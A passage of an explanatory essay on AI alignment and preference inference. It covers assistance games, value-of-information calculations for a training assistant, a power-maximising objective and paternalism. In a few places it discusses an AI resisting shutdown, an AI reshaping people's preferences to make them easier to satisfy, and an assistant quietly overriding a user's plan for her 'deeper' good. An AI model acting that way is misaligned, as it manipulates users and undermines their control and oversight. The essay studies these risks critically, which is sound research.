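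*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can look for preferences that fit together without claiming that people have a perfect reasoner inside them, just as an auditor can find that a firm's accounts don't balance without supposing that the firm employs a perfect bookkeeper. This answers the objection that preference purification relies on bad psychology. However, finding that a person's preferences conflict may not reveal which one is mistaken, and there may be several ways to reconcile them.

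Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient, with only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on, can build a consistent model of the patient's wishes to guide her decision. But she shouldn't claim that this model was in the patient's mind all along. A helper could treat its estimate of someone's long-run objective the same way.

The cafeteria argument also has limits. SuperReasoner may be unable to rank cake and fruit, but he would readily choose fruit over something poisonous. Even though his preferences have gaps, a helper can still do a lot of good where they are clear. This fits Russell's caution about how far underlying preferences exist.

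### Aims that take shape along the way

In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell traces the usual idea of rational action back to Aristotle, who wrote that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." The philosopher John Dewey rejected this division, arguing that people revise their aims as they find out what achieving them involves. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson developed a related view. He argued that people can reason about a vague final aim by specifying it, which means making it more definite in a way that fits their other aims.

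Ines wants to spend her life looking after people, but this doesn't settle whom she will look after or how. Suppose she spends her first hospital placement with patients who return every week for years. She comes to think that looking after someone means knowing them well, and decides she would rather work in a village clinic than an emergency ward. On Richardson's view, she has made her aim more definite. If so, a helper that tried to infer her finished aim when she was eighteen was looking for something that didn't exist yet.

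A defender of Russell would say that she discovered what she had wanted all along. This must be true of some changes. If she finds that she can't sleep after night shifts, for example, she has learnt a fact about herself. One way to separate the two accounts is to ask which she would have preferred if she had started in the emergency ward and seen the clinic second. If she would have preferred the clinic in either order, discovery is the better description. If she would have become attached to whichever came first, her experience helped to create the aim. A nursing school that assigned first placements at random could check whether its students tend to prefer the placement they had first.

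In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as health, beauty or honesty. They propose modelling a decision in three steps, in which a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and then acts.

The second step can fail. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, which is different from being indifferent. An extra $100 on one side would settle the matter if she were indifferent, but it won't help if she can't compare the two lives. Russell's two films might leave her in the same position.

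Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also separate changes of preference that come from learning from changes of value. If a person changes her mind only because she has learnt something, a helper can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But people also take up an art in order to appreciate it more, and drift into new ways of life. Their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones, so more information can't show which to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they don't offer a decisive argument for any one claim, but their distinction is still useful because it explains why a helper can't treat every change of mind as progress towards the truth.

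### From health to the race

Marta took up running at thirty-five because her doctor was worried about her blood pressure. Six years later her blood pressure is normal and she trains for marathons. Her physiotherapist thinks the long runs are damaging her knee and that three short runs a week would do more for her health. An assistant on her phone plans her training. Should it plan for the marathon or for her health?

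If Marta still runs for her health and hasn't noticed that marathon training no longer helps, the race is an outdated subgoal, and she would change her plan once she understood the physiotherapist's advice. The race could also be a target that she feels bad about missing but would rather not have. But if she understands the advice, would keep racing even if it did nothing for her blood pressure, and is glad to be someone who races, then racing has changed from a means to health into an end in itself.

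It would be odd to call this an error. Many of the things people care about most began as means to something else. A child learns the piano to please a parent and becomes a musician, and colleagues who had to share an office become friends. An observer that always traced a subgoal back to its original purpose would wrongly conclude that the musician wanted only to please her parent.

The two films don't settle which aim the assistant should serve. At thirty-five, Marta would have chosen the life with the healthy knee, and at forty-one she chooses the one with the marathons. Russell can say that she has a long-run objective at each age and that her current one counts. This is a good reply if she has no reason to resent how she changed. It is less convincing if a running app drew her into racing with badges and streaks to keep her paying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it isn't obvious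 how to separate legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. Russell raises a related danger in his essay, that an AI system might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Helping without knowing the aim

The assistant has four options. It can serve Marta's current subgoal by planning for the marathon, or redirect her towards her inferred objective by scheduling short runs. It can also ask her what she wants, or keep her choices open, for example by protecting her knee while keeping her fit enough to race.

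Russell and other researchers study such choices as assistance games. In the simplest version, a person and a robot act in the same environment, and the robot's only aim is to get the person what she wants. She knows what that is, but the robot starts with only a set of possibilities and a degree of belief in each, which it updates as it watches her act. Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer just watches, an assistance game has a person who knows the robot is there and may act to teach it. For example, Marta might do a short run to show the assistant that she wants more of them.

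According to Russell, a robot that is unsure of the person's preferences never has a reason to stop her from switching it off, under the assumptions of the basic model. If it expects her to switch it off only when it is doing harm, letting her do so can only improve the result by its own standards. Such a robot also tends to leave parts of the world alone when it doesn't know how much she values them.

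If the robot could never learn anything more, it could average over the possible objectives and act on the average. This is a poor policy when more evidence may come, because asking a question or waiting briefly may be worth more than acting immediately.

### When a question is worth its cost

The assistant believes with probability 0.6 that Marta still runs mainly for her health. Let planning for the marathon be worth 2 to her in either case. Redirecting her to short runs is worth 6 if the assistant is right about her aim and −6 if it is wrong. On average, redirecting is worth

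0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−6) = 1.2

This is less than 2, so an assistant that couldn't ask should plan for the marathon, even though it thinks she probably cares more about her health. Redirecting her would be the better choice only if the assistant were more than two-thirds sure that she cares more about her health.

If it asks first and gets a true answer, it can redirect her when health is her aim and plan for the marathon when it isn't. On average, this is worth

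0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4

minus the cost of asking. Among these three policies, asking is best if it costs less than 2.4, the difference between 4.4 and 2. The cost includes the interruption and Marta's annoyance if the assistant asks too often.

A question is most valuable when the assistant is least sure what to do. Asking is worth up to 2.7 at a probability of two-thirds, but only 0.4 at 95 per cent. A bad planner model can therefore remove the assistant's reason to check by making it overconfident. The whole-route observer in the two-door example was 95 per cent sure of the walker's goal and wrong. If the burden of asking were more than 0.4, an assistant with the same misplaced confidence would redirect Marta without checking, and she would end up with −6.

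The calculation assumes that Marta knows the answer. If her answers were right only 80 per cent of the time, whichever aim she had, asking would yield 3.28 on average before subtracting its drawbacks, and would be worthwhile only if those drawbacks came to less than 1.28. If her answers were right less than about 57 per cent of the time, the assistant should plan for the marathon whatever she said, so it would gain nothing by asking.

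She may also have no settled aim to report. "Do you run for your health?" and "Would you give up racing?" could lead her to different conclusions, just as choosing and pricing did for the gamblers. She might then be forming an aim as she answers, even if she seems to be reporting one. This isn't always bad, since people can decide what they want by thinking about a question. But it means the wording matters, and the assistant shouldn't treat one reply as permanent.

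If Marta needs time to find out, the assistant can keep her options open. Suppose a month of lighter training would be worth 5 in the end if she decides that she runs for her health, and 1.5 if she decides on the marathon. If she will know by the end of the month, and the probabilities are still 0.6 for health and 0.4 for the marathon, the lighter training has an expected value of 3.6. Asking now is best only if it reduces the value of the outcome by less than 0.8.

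The numbers also leave out Marta's interest in making the decision herself and what she would learn from a mistake. A sore knee that recovers in a week counts the same as one that never recovers, unless the values already reflect the difference. Most importantly, someone has to supply the 6 and the −6, and a helper that doesn't know what Marta wants can't look them up.

### Power to reach many goals

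*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The system forms no beliefs about people's actual goals, because these change and behaviour can't identify them.

For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability that the person would reach it if she tried, allowing for her habits and limited rationality. With one of the settings they suggest, her power is

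power = log₂(sum of the squared probabilities)

Suppose that with a sound knee, Marta could reach any one of four goals for certain, including running a marathon and walking in the mountains at seventy. The squared probabilities sum to 4, so her power is 2, equivalent to two free yes-or-no choices. If a bad knee cuts her chance of reaching two of those goals to a half, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and her power falls to 1.3. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more than gambles. The system therefore has a reason to protect the knee even if it doesn't know which of the four goals she has.

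Heitzig and Potham's full objective also gives extra weight to people with little power and takes future power into account. They expect it to encourage a system to communicate well, follow orders and avoid irreversible changes. The system maximises the objective only "softly", choosing better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. This is meant to limit the damage if the measure is slightly wrong. They cautiously suggest that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on what people seem to want.

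The proposal is attractive when a helper knows very little. Russell's essay reports a similar result for assistance games, where a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still take actions that give her more options. The two approaches differ once the helper learns more. If Marta makes it clear that she cares only about racing, the robot in an assistance game can concentrate on that, while Heitzig and Potham's system still counts every goal on its list.

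Counting goals equally can give strange results. A town with eight jobs that Ines doesn't want would give her a power of 3, and a town with only a nursing job would give her a power of 0. The designers could count only worthwhile goals, but they would then have to judge what is worthwhile, which the proposal tries to avoid.

People also have to give up options to achieve anything that takes years. Ines can't qualify as a nurse while keeping every other career equally open. A helper that valued open options too highly might make it harder for her to commit, so keeping options open works better as a policy before she has decided.

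### Who decides what is better for her

Suppose the assistant quietly replaces Marta's long runs with short ones because it has inferred that she really wants to be healthy. She could object that this is paternalism, overriding or steering someone's choices for their own good. The assistant might reply that it is only giving her what she wants on a deeper level. Infante and colleagues' criticism gives us reason to be suspicious of this reply. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is openly putting their own judgement above the child's. A planner who calls an adult's choice a mistake can do much the same thing while claiming to respect her judgement. If she has no deeper preference on the matter, the planner is relying on their own opinion instead.

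The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who favour gentle steering, argue that some influence is unavoidable. The cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and customers who take whatever is there have no fixed preference for the manager to follow. Marta's assistant also has to suggest some plan first, and many people will accept the first suggestion. Thoma (2020) describes the same difficulty for economists who want to avoid paternalism, because people's choices vary with context even when the change doesn't seem relevant. Telling the assistant to respect Marta's choice is not enough guidance if she makes two conflicting choices.

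Even if influence is unavoidable, the helper can choose what kind to use. Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion from methods that exploit flaws in people's decision-making. The assistant could show Marta the physiotherapist's report, explain why it recommends short runs and let her choose. If she has overlooked the damage to her knee, this will probably be enough. If she has come to value the race for itself, she can say so and keep her plan. Persuasion also lets her correct the assistant when its inference is wrong.

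Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should try to meet the standards of a good assistant, which society has to agree on, instead of trying to satisfy a person's preferences. In their view, a good assistant doesn't claim to know which option is best when a choice is hard, and helps the person make an informed decision. It also recognises that the person's values can take priority over an immediate request. These two aims can conflict. If Marta asks for a hard training plan the day after telling the assistant to protect her knee at all costs, the assistant must either question her request or ignore her earlier instruction.

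The assistant should give her earlier instruction more weight if she meant it to bind her later, as when someone asks a friend to hide their cigarettes, and less if she has since thought about the risk and changed her mind. If one more long run could injure the knee permanently, the assistant has a good reason to ask again even if the question annoys her, because she would still have the injury in ten years, when she may want something different.
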